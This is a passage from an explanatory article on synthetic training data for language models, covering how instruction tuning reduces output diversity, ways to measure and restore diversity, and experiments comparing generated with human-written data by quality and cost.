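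This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage in the training of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised training on example responses, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences, so most of the loss happened before preference training. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised training preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that the most damaging stage differs between families of models.

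### What the diversity measures miss

The most direct way to measure diversity is to sort examples by task and count the tasks. Honovich and colleagues did this by hand for 200 examples from Unnatural Instructions and found 117 distinct tasks. The most common were question answering (11 examples) and sentiment analysis (10). Because 85 tasks appeared only once, the chance that the next example would be a new task is about 42%, by a standard estimate that divides the number of one-off tasks by the sample size. The full dataset must therefore contain far more than 117 tasks.

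The number of tasks counted depends on how finely a person divides them. Honovich and colleagues counted arithmetic, geometry and "general math puzzles" as three tasks, while question answering could cover almost any subject. Reading the examples is also slow.

A program can estimate diversity by extracting the main verb of each instruction and its object, such as "write" and "poem", and counting the distinct pairs. Wang and colleagues described the Self-Instruct data this way. The method is quick, but it counts "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose verses on the ocean" as different pairs, and requests to explain the causes of the French and Russian revolutions as the same pair. Many questions, such as "Who was the first US president?", have no suitable pair.

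Embeddings avoid some of these problems because they reflect meaning. For *n* examples, the mean pairwise similarity is:

mean similarity = sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

The main weakness of mean pairwise similarity is that it can hide many duplicates. Suppose 1,000 examples have a mean similarity of 0.300, and a developer replaces half of them with exact copies of the other half. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs are now identical, so the mean rises to only about 0.301, even though half the dataset is redundant. Averaging each example's distance to its nearest neighbor would reveal the problem, because every distance would be zero.

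None of these measures takes correctness into account. A set of nonsensical questions about unrelated subjects would look very diverse.

### Creative questions, cautious answers

Unnatural Instructions first samples a task, for diversity, and then decodes the output greedily, for correctness. Honovich and colleagues compared this two-step method with a one-step version that added an output field to the template and sampled the whole example at once. Student models trained on 2,000 examples scored 46.9 ± 0.3 with the two-step method and 45.2 ± 0.6 with the one-step version.

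The researchers suspect that the random sampling needed for varied inputs made the one-step answers less accurate. The improvement from splitting the work is fairly small, perhaps because greedy decoding can't help when a model's most probable answer is wrong.

*Intent Factored Generation* has the model first sample keywords or a summary at a higher temperature, then write the full response based on them. This varies the idea behind the response without making every word more random.

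### A base model to invent, a tuned model to correct

*BARE* uses a base model to write the draft and an instruction-tuned model to edit it, rather than two decoding settings. For grade-school math, the editing prompt contains instructions to clarify the wording and correct errors without changing the theme.

Given three examples each, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote math problems with a mean similarity of 0.313, and the tuned version wrote problems with a mean similarity of 0.421, even though it ran at a higher temperature. In another test, the models wrote 500 messages for 20 online discussion groups and chose the group themselves. The base model covered 19 of the groups, and the tuned model covered 14.

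The base model's math problems were individually worse, passing as real 44% of the time, compared with 51% for the tuned model's. This measure is biased toward typical text. If GPT-4o guessed at random, generated examples would pass 75% of the time, but some generated datasets scored well above that, probably because GPT-4o picked unusual real examples as the worst.

The main test was whether the data improved a student, the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. Each dataset had 1,000 math problems, and the researchers tested the student on 500 questions from GSM8K:

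| Who wrote the problems | Who edited them | Mean similarity | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 21.8% |
| Tuned Llama | Nobody | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | Nobody | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama | Tuned Llama | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | Tuned Llama | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

Editing left the drafts almost as similar to one another as before, so the variety has to come from the first draft. With either editor, drafts from the base model produced a better student than drafts from the tuned model, by 4.4 points with Llama and 5 with GPT-4o. With 500 questions, either gap alone could be due to chance, but the two together are stronger evidence.

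Correctness mattered at least as much as diversity. Replacing the Llama editor with GPT-4o added 5.4 points to the tuned drafts and 6 to the base ones. The repetitive drafts edited by GPT-4o did slightly better than the varied drafts edited by Llama. A developer who could make only one improvement might reasonably choose the better editor.

The evidence that unedited tuned data harms the student is weaker. The student's score after training on this data is 17.8% in the main results, but 22.4% in the table for the editing test, which appears to use the same data. If the second figure is right, varied but flawed data and clean but repetitive data were equally useless to this student.

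The method did not always do better. On programming questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model's output was less diverse than the tuned model's because it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. A student model trained on the edited drafts scored 25.6%, and one trained on the tuned model's own questions scored 26.0%.

These results may also explain why the Unnatural Instructions student did worse when GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs. There, text-davinci-002 answered GPT-3's tasks without changing them, including any that made no sense, whereas the editor in *BARE* could fix the question as well as the answer.

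### Prompts that ask for variety

Working with a base model is inconvenient, and the most capable models are usually available only in tuned form. The researchers therefore tested whether a prompt could make GPT-4o equally varied when it wrote math problems:

| How the problems were requested | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Separate requests | 0.427 |
| Separate requests with random examples | 0.463 |
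| One at a time, each different from the last ones | 0.398 |
| Several in one response | 0.347 |
| A different persona for each request | 0.308 |
| Base Llama, for comparison | 0.313 |

Personas matched the base model on this measure, but the researchers attributed this more to flavor text than to the content of the problems. For example, a problem about a nurse and one about a beekeeper can both require multiplying 12 by 5. GPT-4o was more useful for editing drafts from the small 8-billion-parameter base model. Training on the edited drafts produced a better student than training on data from any of the prompts, on all four tasks tested. That comparison somewhat favors editing, since the prompted problems did not get a second pass.

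Zhang and colleagues found that a prompting method called verbalized sampling works better. The model writes several responses at once and gives each a probability. In a typical version, the instruction is to sample five responses from the full distribution, or only from responses with a probability below 0.10.

The method relies on a model's ability to describe a distribution that its own answers don't follow. A model asked to name a US state mostly answers California or Texas, because those are the most probable answers. If it is asked for a distribution over states instead, the most probable answer is a realistic distribution. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of web text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap and traces it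 to the training that makes models follow instructions.

For poems written by Tülu 3, verbalized sampling kept diversity at about 30%, while with direct requests it fell to 10.8%. In a separate test, people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain list of jokes scored 2.93, and a list with probabilities scored 3.01, so nearly all the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues also compare separate requests with lists and with asking for one answer after another in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*.

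To test the method on training data, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition math questions. A different model, Qwen3 32B, wrote all the solutions. They then trained three small Qwen models on each dataset and averaged their scores on three benchmarks:

| How the questions were requested | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.8 |
| One per request | 30.6 |
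| One per request, after reasoning | 33.7 |
| Five per request | 34.3 |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 36.9 |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5 |

Student models trained on questions requested one at a time scored worse on average than models with no training. Requesting a plain list of questions instead raised the average by 3.7 points, and also asking for probabilities raised it by another 1.8. The same model solved every question, so better solutions are unlikely to explain these differences, unless some prompts led to questions that were easier to solve correctly.

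On creative writing, both plain lists and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered the quality of individual responses, though less so in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. If that trend continues, verbalized sampling should work better with current generators than with those in the experiment.

### Keeping track of what already exists

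Even with a good prompt, a model's output will eventually become repetitive if each request is made without reference to earlier output. *METASYNTH* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a coordinating model access to the earlier output. Claude 3 Sonnet served as both the coordinator and the "experts" it calls on. For a financial document, one expert extracts keywords from existing documents, another writes a new document about them, and a third summarizes it. If an analyst expert finds the new document too similar to the earlier ones, the coordinator adds related keywords and assigns the writing to a different expert, such as a venture capitalist instead of a fintech entrepreneur.

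The comparison method was a fixed template that contained five real documents and earlier output, with an instruction to write something different. These are some of the results for finance:

| Measure | Template | MetaSynth | Real web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between documents | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.304 |
| Mean distance to the nearest document | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.236 |
| Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | 3.67 | 3.15 | 2.74 |
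| Rarity of vocabulary | 8.56 | 8.92 | 8.13 |

The nearest-neighbor distance rose by 54%, but the average distance rose by only 4%. MetaSynth seems to have been good at avoiding near repeats but did little to widen the range of subjects. Riaz and colleagues write that its diversity approaches that of real training text, which is too favorable given the gaps in the first two rows. The vocabulary measure is a poor guide here because, by that measure, real text is the least diverse of the three.

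The researchers then continued training Mistral 7B on 25 million tokens of whole texts, rather than instruction tuning it. With half real documents and half MetaSynth documents, the average score rose from 63.4 to 65.2 in finance and from 52.9 to 55.0 in biomedicine. Replacing the MetaSynth half with template documents gave 63.2 and 50.5. The same model wrote both kinds of document, so the difference is good evidence for the method. Adding generated instructions and responses to the MetaSynth documents gave the best results, 66.0 and 60.2, but there was no equivalent for the template method to compare them with.

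MetaSynth took about 3.6 minutes to generate one document, compared with a few seconds for the template, and the process often broke down. Its finance documents also repeatedly covered cryptocurrency, decentralized finance and environmental investing. Riaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn that automatic measures may not match people's judgment of diversity.

Dynamic Context Evolution keeps track more cheaply, at about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, first had GPT-5 mini write five exam questions in each of 200 separate requests. Of the questions from the last 50 requests, 34% were near copies (cosine similarity above 0.85) of questions from the first 50 requests. The figure was 4% for packaging ideas and 8.4% for creative writing prompts. The dataset fills up with the questions the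 model is most likely to write. The model itself does not become more repetitive, because every request starts afresh.

The method limits repetition in three ways. First, the model estimates the probability that another model would produce the same idea, and a program drops ideas with a probability of 0.10 or more. Second, the program compares the remaining ideas with everything accepted so far and rejects near copies. Third, it rewrites the prompt for each batch, listing recent ideas, crowded subjects and neglected categories, and rotating between strategies such as reversing an assumption or borrowing from another industry.

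Near copies fell to 0% in all three subjects, which is the main result, but any method with this filter would score 0% because the filter and the measure use the same threshold of 0.85. With a different embedding model, even ordinary prompting produced only 0.8% near copies among the packaging ideas.

The number of distinct groups of packaging ideas is better evidence. The full method produced 17 or 18 groups in each of three runs, while ordinary prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. The duplicate filter alone produced nine in its single run, so the changing prompts probably widened the range. But the comparison depends on the settings, because ordinary prompting had more groups when the researchers allowed groups of three ideas instead of five. A combined measure of how unusual the ideas were and how new they remained showed no significant difference.

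Changing the prompt also saves money by reducing repeats. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, the duplicate filter rejected 30.1% of ideas when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed.

The probability filter is harder to justify for instruction data. It would have dropped 852 of 1,000 ideas from ordinary prompting, and 826 of those were not near copies of anything. The model's estimates also had almost no relationship to how typical an idea was. Their correlation with distance from the center of the data was −0.065. Someone who wants surprising ideas may not mind, but an assistant also needs to handle obvious requests. The method also doesn't test whether an idea would work, and one published result is a package that turns to liquid on contact with water.

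### How filters narrow the data

Filtering for correctness can accidentally reduce diversity. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 math problems and 1,000 requests for poems, and a reward model tends to score the math higher. If 600 problems and 200 poems pass the threshold, poems fall from half the data to a quarter. RIP and the grading filter in *AlpaGasus* both shifted the mix of tasks in this way.

A single threshold probably narrows the data within each topic too. If people rate typical text higher, a reward model trained on their ratings will tend to score it higher as well. A developer who uses a tuned generator and then a reward filter may select for typical text twice.

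*Generative Data Refinement* avoids both problems by rewriting examples instead of discarding them. It starts from real data, such as messages that contain private details, and has a model change only what is unsuitable. The results keep much of the originals' variety because each one corresponds to a real text. But a developer needs to have the real data, and rewriting it can take up to about a third of the computation needed to train on it. The editing step in *BARE* works on the same principle but starts from a base model's drafts.

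Diversity filters can also remove too much data. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers on their generated data to sort exam questions by category. With a similarity limit of 0.85, they had only 54 training examples in the five categories they tested, and the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed and false matches, was 12.7%. Relaxing the limit to 0.90 gave 164 examples and a score of 44.9%. The stricter limit still accepted 919 of 1,000 questions, so the shortage seems to have come mostly from spreading the questions over too many categories.

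For packaging ideas, relaxing the limit lowered the score from 30.5% to 14.2%. The relaxed dataset had 22 categories, compared with nine in the original, which makes the task harder, so the drop does not show that near copies hurt the score. Both results suggest that a student model needs several examples of each thing it has to learn, and that it may learn poorly from a dataset of one-off examples.

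### How much diversity is enough

Diversity is most useful when it covers cases that the student model will encounter in use. Greenstein and colleagues applied this to examples that teach a model to call other programs. An earlier dataset used US dollars for most currency requests, so it would give a student few examples of other currencies. Their method generates several candidates, drops the invalid ones, and keeps those that most increase the diversity of the existing set.

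Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% on a standard benchmark after training on 1,793 of these examples, compared with 77.8% and 77.1% after training on equally large samples from two earlier datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. The three datasets were about equally correct, but the new one also included deliberately confusing alternatives to the right program, so diversity may not explain all of the improvement. The model trained on the new data was slightly worse than the others at recognizing when no program was suitable, at 92.9% against 95.4% and 97.5%.

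When a request needed several programs, the researchers first tried to vary the details of every call. This raised the diversity scores, but too many of the combinations were implausible, so the researchers settled for varying one call per example and having the model fill in the rest to match.

A sensible target is therefore the diversity of the requests and answers the student should learn, not the highest possible score. Skobelev and colleagues make this precise with the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same:

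C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The three jokes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a collision probability of 0.46. Dividing 1 by this gives about 2.2, the number of equally likely jokes that would be just as repetitive. For the model that plays rock 99% of the time, the result is about 1.02 moves, compared with three if it played each move equally often.

The ratio *R* is a model's collision probability divided by that of the people it is meant to imitate. The model is too repetitive if *R* is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. On survey questions, three of the four small tuned models in the study had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured the similarity of programs instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

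### Is the trade-off a law?

Some of the conflict between correctness and diversity is unavoidable, because when a question has one right answer, correct answers can differ only in wording. But the questions can still vary. A dataset can contain a million different arithmetic problems, each with one correct answer, so a developer can look for variety in the questions and accuracy in the answers.

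For a single model and prompt, changing the temperature usually trades some correctness for diversity, or the reverse. This was true before instruction tuning existed, since sampling from a base model's full range also includes its least reliable text. *BARE* and verbalized sampling show that this tradeoff can be improved. At least in math, both produced more diverse data and a better student model than direct requests to a tuned model did.

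Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised tuning does not have to make a model repetitive. Their analysis splits the expected ratio into three effects:

expected R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C

*C* is the collision probability of the target, such as a group of survey respondents. Variance is how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to another, and bias is how far their average is from the target. Variance and bias both increase repetition. Alignment can increase or reduce it, depending on whether the bias favors answers that are already common in the target.

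Suppose the right probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained model always gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The variance is zero and the squared bias is 0.02, but the alignment is −0.10 because the model gives the most common answer too low a probability. The ratio is 1 − 0.08/0.46, or about 0.83, so the model's answers are too varied.

The researchers also prove a limit on the error:

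|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL

KL is the model's average extra prediction error on the target's text compared with a perfect model. If training reduces KL to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. In the experiments, more training on human answers moved the typical ratios toward 1 from above and below. With enough survey data, the typical ratios for all four models came close to 1.

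This is good evidence that repetition is not built into language models or supervised tuning. The method is less helpful to a developer who wants entirely new tasks, because it needs a sample of the target to learn from. The proof also covers only diversity, so a model could produce answers as varied as people's and still get them wrong.

If the ratings used in preference training favor typical text, collecting more of them will not remove the bias, but developers can change the training objective. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which selects rare, high-quality responses, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on a range of valid outputs. Both methods require control over the generator's training, so a developer who rents a commercial model still has to get variety from the prompt or from a separate base model.

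## How does generated data compare with data written by people?

Generated data has often trained a student model about as well as human data, at a small fraction of the price. When one kind works better, it is usually the kind that more closely resembles the test. Clean comparisons are rare because most generated datasets start from something people wrote, and many recent "human" datasets pair people's questions with a model's answers.

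### The same student on both kinds of data

In 2022, Honovich and colleagues trained two copies of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model with identical settings. They trained one on 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, the human-built collection that had supplied their seeds, and the other on 64,000 examples from Unnatural Instructions, their generated dataset. They trained a third copy on all 240,670 generated examples, including those with reworded instructions.

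| Benchmark | No training | Human-built, 64,000 | Generated, 64,000 | Generated and reworded, 240,670 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0 test tasks | 40.2 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, rewritten as questions | 0.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

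Most of the T0 tasks involve deciding whether one statement follows from another. BIG-bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models.

With datasets of equal size, the model trained on human-built data scored about two points higher on test tasks from the same collection as that data. The model trained on generated data scored higher on the T0 tasks, on LMentry and on BIG-bench Hard in its original format.

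The reason seems to be that the generated data made the student better at coping with unfamiliar formats, not at the tasks themselves. The two BIG-bench rows cover the same 23 tasks, but for the second row other researchers had rewritten each task as a question with clear instructions. The generated data led by almost six points in the original format and had no lead in the rewritten one. Adding the rewordings raised the score in the original format by another 12 points and left the other score unchanged.

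The paper's headline gains over human-built data, 18 points on BIG-bench Hard and 16 on LMentry, come from the last column of the table, which compares 240,670 generated examples with 64,000 human-built ones. With equal numbers of examples, the gains are about 6 and 7 points. The larger comparison still has some value, because the extra examples came from rewording, which takes little effort and helped on LMentry even when the researchers held the number of examples fixed. But a model could have reworded the human-written instructions just as easily, and comparing against that larger set would have been fairer.

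Retraining the human-data model was important too. Tk-Instruct, an existing T5 model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, scored 45.6 on the collection's test tasks. The researchers' own version, which used a slightly different base model, a different sample of the data and different training settings, scored 54.0. Their student, trained on generated data, scored six points higher than the published model but two points lower than the retrained one. Comparing it only with the published model would have made generated data look better than human data on this test.

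Much larger human-built collections still had an advantage. FLAN-T5, trained on about 14 million examples from converted research datasets, scored 39.3 on the original BIG-bench Hard tasks and 52.2 on LMentry.

### A different test, a different winner

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3. They trained one copy on the Self-Instruct data and others on samples of 50,000 examples from the two main human-built collections. These are the scores on 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions:

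| What GPT-3 trained on | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| T0's training data | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| OpenAI's private human data (InstructGPT) | 40.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

A good part of the 33-point improvement from Self-Instruct probably came from GPT-3 learning to give an answer and then stop. Without instruction tuning, GPT-3 fails to stop, which ROUGE-L penalizes heavily, so its starting score was misleadingly low. A T5 model one-sixteenth the size, also without instruction tuning, scored 25.7.

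The comparison with InstructGPT is more informative, since that model also started from GPT-3 and had already learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues chose the version in the table, text-davinci-001, because its training was closest to that of their own model. The Self-Instruct model scored within a point of it, using 175 human-written seed tasks instead of a staff of contractors.

Training on Super-NaturalInstructions gave a much higher score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the similar style and format of its training and test tasks. Human ratings on the 252 practical tasks support this explanation. Using a four-level scale, raters scored the Self-Instruct model far above the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, the reverse of the order in the table.

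When the researchers counted responses with minor flaws as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was 5 percentage points behind text-davinci-001. OpenAI's two later versions did better still. Training on generated data gave much better results than training on human data converted from academic datasets, but slightly worse results than training on the human data OpenAI had commissioned for real requests.

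The practical test is also biased, because the people who wrote and rated its tasks were developing Self-Instruct, and they and their labmates had written the seed tasks. Their idea of a useful request shaped both the training data and the test. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Generating more data did not close the remaining gap. Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions leveled off after a few hundred instructions, and human ratings leveled off at about 16,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark scores leveled off early because their generated tasks were so unlike those in the benchmark. Honovich and colleagues found no such plateau. Each doubling of either dataset, up to 64,000 examples, added roughly the same number of points. One likely reason is that their seeds came from Super-NaturalInstructions,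 so each new example resembled the test tasks.

### What a correct example costs

The 64,000 core examples in Unnatural Instructions cost $0.02 each, or $1,280 in total. The same amount would buy only 2,560 human-written examples at $0.50 each, the low end of the estimate that Honovich and colleagues cite. Counting the rewordings as examples lowers the generated price to $0.01 each. When the researchers compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets, training on generated data gave better results, even on the test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

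The $0.50 is a reasonable price for commissioning new examples, but Super-NaturalInstructions took most of its answers from existing datasets. Once someone had written a task definition, adding another thousand examples of that task cost very little.

The price per example also ignores errors. A fairer measure is:

cost per correct example = (cost of writing + cost of checking) / share correct

In Unnatural Instructions, 56.5% of the sampled examples were correct. At $0.02 per generated example, each correct one cost about $0.035. A human-written example cost $0.50, about 14 times as much. But the incorrect examples remain in the dataset, and someone would have to check every example to remove them.

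For illustration, suppose that checking an example takes one minute, the checker earns $15 an hour, and people get 10% of their examples wrong. Checking then adds $0.25 to the cost of each example.

| Data | Writing | Checking | Share correct | Cost per correct example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, unchecked | $0.02 | none | 56.5% | $0.035 |
| Human, unchecked | $0.50 | none | 90% | $0.56 |
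| Generated, checked | $0.02 | $0.25 | 56.5% | $0.48 |
| Human, checked | $0.50 | $0.25 | 90% | $0.83 |

Generated data costs a little over half as much as human data when people check it, compared with a sixteenth when they don't. Most of the saving therefore depends on tolerating errors or having a model do the checking. The assumed human error rate matters less, unless it is as high as in the logic dataset FOLIO.

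*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking can take up much of the budget even when a model does it. The experiment compared human and generated data on equal budgets, using preference pairs instead of ordinary instruction examples. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and responses, and a larger model judged each pair 32 times, with the label set by majority vote.

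Generating the conversations for a general helpfulness dataset cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, more than 98% of the total. The total came to about one cent per pair, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labeled pair.

The researchers used each dataset to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A separate model judged whether the trained models' responses were better than reference responses. Most of the benefit of generated data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and spending more helped little or even made results worse. Human data had little effect at those budgets, because $1,000 bought only 769 pairs. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with $13,000 of human data than their best result with generated data. None did so on summarization, where Llama 3.1 8B won 59% of comparisons after training on human data and 72% after training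 on generated data.

The price for human annotation comes from a project that paid people to provoke harmful responses from a model, so it is a rough guide to other kinds of annotation. Varying it from $1.00 to $1.60 did not change the pattern. Using a model as the judge is a larger concern. On 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with each of two researchers 66% to 78% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summarization. The judge was about as consistent with people as people were with one another. This is reassuring about the judge, but it also shows how uncertain the labels are.

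The results depended heavily on the source of the human data. HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' responses under written guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. A dataset that inferred preferences from Reddit comment scores left all three models worse than they were without training. Reddit scores also reflect humor and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Removing duplicates and restricting the topics did not solve the problem.

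Combining human and generated data had mixed results. In the Self-Instruct experiment, it raised GPT-3's score from 49.5 to 51.6. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on generated data, but on average the mixture almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. For summarization, spending 1% of the budget on generated data bought about 6,700 pairs and reduced the human pairs only from 10,000 to 9,900. Llama won fewer comparisons with this mixture than with human data alone, so the generated pairs seem to have done slight harm.

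### When people write only the instructions

Most comparisons change both the instructions and the responses, so they can't show which part matters. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) separated the two by having open models write new responses to human-written instructions. They took the instructions from the first messages of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats between people and 25 language models. After removing duplicate messages and conversations flagged as toxic, they had 453,889 instructions.

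For comparison, they used Magpie, in which a chat model writes the user's message itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10:

| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Human instructions | Magpie instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

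The same model wrote the responses within each row, so the instructions are the most likely reason for the gaps. A third comparison, with 300,000 examples, gave 6.54 and 6.40, but in that one a larger model had answered the human-written instructions.

However, some of the 0.59-point gap could come from unequal selection. The researchers reduced their dataset to 49,052 examples by having a model score all 453,055 and keeping the top 11%. Selection is a less likely explanation for Gemma, because the unselected set of human instructions scored 6.40, still well above Magpie's 5.82, although that set was also more than twice as large.

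MT-Bench may also favor the human instructions because the research group that collected the chats created the test, and both reflect what people ask a general chatbot. Models trained on human instructions might do less well on a test of specialized tool use, for example. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the results could also depend a good deal on which questions were chosen.

Training on real users' instructions did not always give the better result. OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 after training on them and 6.85 after training on a Magpie dataset. With the human instructions, the model scored higher on the first question of each pair (7.50 to 7.16) but much lower on the follow-up (5.39 to 6.50). The Magpie dataset contained conversations with several turns, while the human dataset had only single exchanges. Ma and colleagues treat the first-turn result as sufficient evidence for their data. That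 is fair for judging the instructions, but in this case Magpie was the better choice for a developer who wants a model that can hold a conversation.

The responses mattered more than who wrote the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on the human instructions with the best of their original 2023 responses, and 6.82 when trained on the same instructions with new responses from Llama 3.1 405B. That gain of 2.67 points is more than four times the difference in score between human and Magpie instructions.

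The same approach worked in Japanese with machine-translated instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench after training on the translated dataset, compared with 3.85 after training on a Japanese Self-Instruct dataset generated by GPT-4. The translated dataset was almost nine times as large and had responses from a newer model, so who wrote the instructions is only one of several possible reasons for the higher score.

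CoT-Self-Instruct gave the opposite result, with generated instructions outperforming real ones from WildChat. However, its generator worked from filtered WildChat instructions, whereas Magpie's worked without examples. Both results are consistent with real requests being valuable, either as training data or as material for a model to build on.

### Small sets chosen by hand

In 2023, some researchers argued that a developer needs very little instruction data if people choose it carefully. The best-known evidence was LIMA, a version of the largest LLaMA model (65 billion parameters) that a team led by researchers at Meta trained on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others. People preferred LIMA's responses to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 generated examples, and judged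 them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

LIMA supported the idea that instruction tuning mainly teaches a style of response, but it did not isolate the effect of using human rather than generated data. LIMA excluded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, while Alpaca's prompt asked for outputs under 100 words. People often prefer fuller answers, so length could explain part of LIMA's advantage over Alpaca. Careful selection also helped in *AlpaGasus*, both with Alpaca's generated data and with the human-written Dolly data.

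A small human dataset can also make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on human preferences between summaries, its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 pairs. The model needed about 6,000 pairs to return to its starting level. The other two models could barely summarize before training and showed no such fall. The researchers suggest that a little data can disrupt an existing skill, while improving it takes more. LIMA's examples were more carefully chosen, but its base model also had much less instruction-following skill to lose.

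### What developers mix now

Recent open recipes usually include some human-written instructions, but models write most of the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest account. The instruction-tuning data for its ordinary chat model has about 2.15 million prompts. Three sources make up 19% of them: about 302,000 prompts come from WildChat users, 100,000 from Aya, a multilingual collection by volunteers, and 7,000 from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Another 4% come from FLAN's converted research datasets, and much of the rest is generated, including 255,000 math and programming prompts that use personas.

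Olmo 3's developers replaced responses from older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, they had DeepSeek R1 write responses to the WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya prompts. In OpenAssistant's case, this meant replacing responses written by people while keeping their prompts.

Another experiment measured the effect of adding each source to a base mixture of 100,000 examples. Adding WildChat raised the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of the other seven additions raised it above 6.8. Adding Aya's prompts, which people also wrote, lowered it to 4.9, so human authorship alone can't explain the effect of WildChat. WildChat's prompts are also similar to those in AlpacaEval, and its responses come from capable GPT models.

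The AlpacaEval result calls for some caution, since *Olmo 3* notes that model judges tend to prefer longer responses. WildChat had little effect on benchmarks with fixed answers. For example, it raised the math score from 6.6 to 6.9 and lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 25.2 to 23.7.

Generated prompts were at least as useful as real users' prompts for the reasoning model. Adding persona prompts with checkable constraints raised its average score from 39.2 to 45.9, while adding real users' prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant raised it to 44.2. The persona prompts helped most with following precise instructions, and the real users' prompts helped most with chat.

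Prompts written by people need cleaning too. The Olmo developers removed or reduced excessive greetings and requests for images. In one set of 57,819 general chat prompts, collected for a later stage of training, a few fictional characters accounted for a surprising number of role-play requests. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times. The developers limited each character to ten examples. Human data can therefore be repetitive for a different reason from generated data, because a few enthusiastic users can send the same kind of request repeatedly.

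Other recipes use very different proportions:

| Dataset | Size | Human-written part |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | No Robots (9,500) and OpenAssistant (7,132), besides other sources |
| PLLuM, for Polish | 77,574 | 38,106 written or adapted by people, just under half |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron chat data | 100,000 sampled | Synthetic dialogues |

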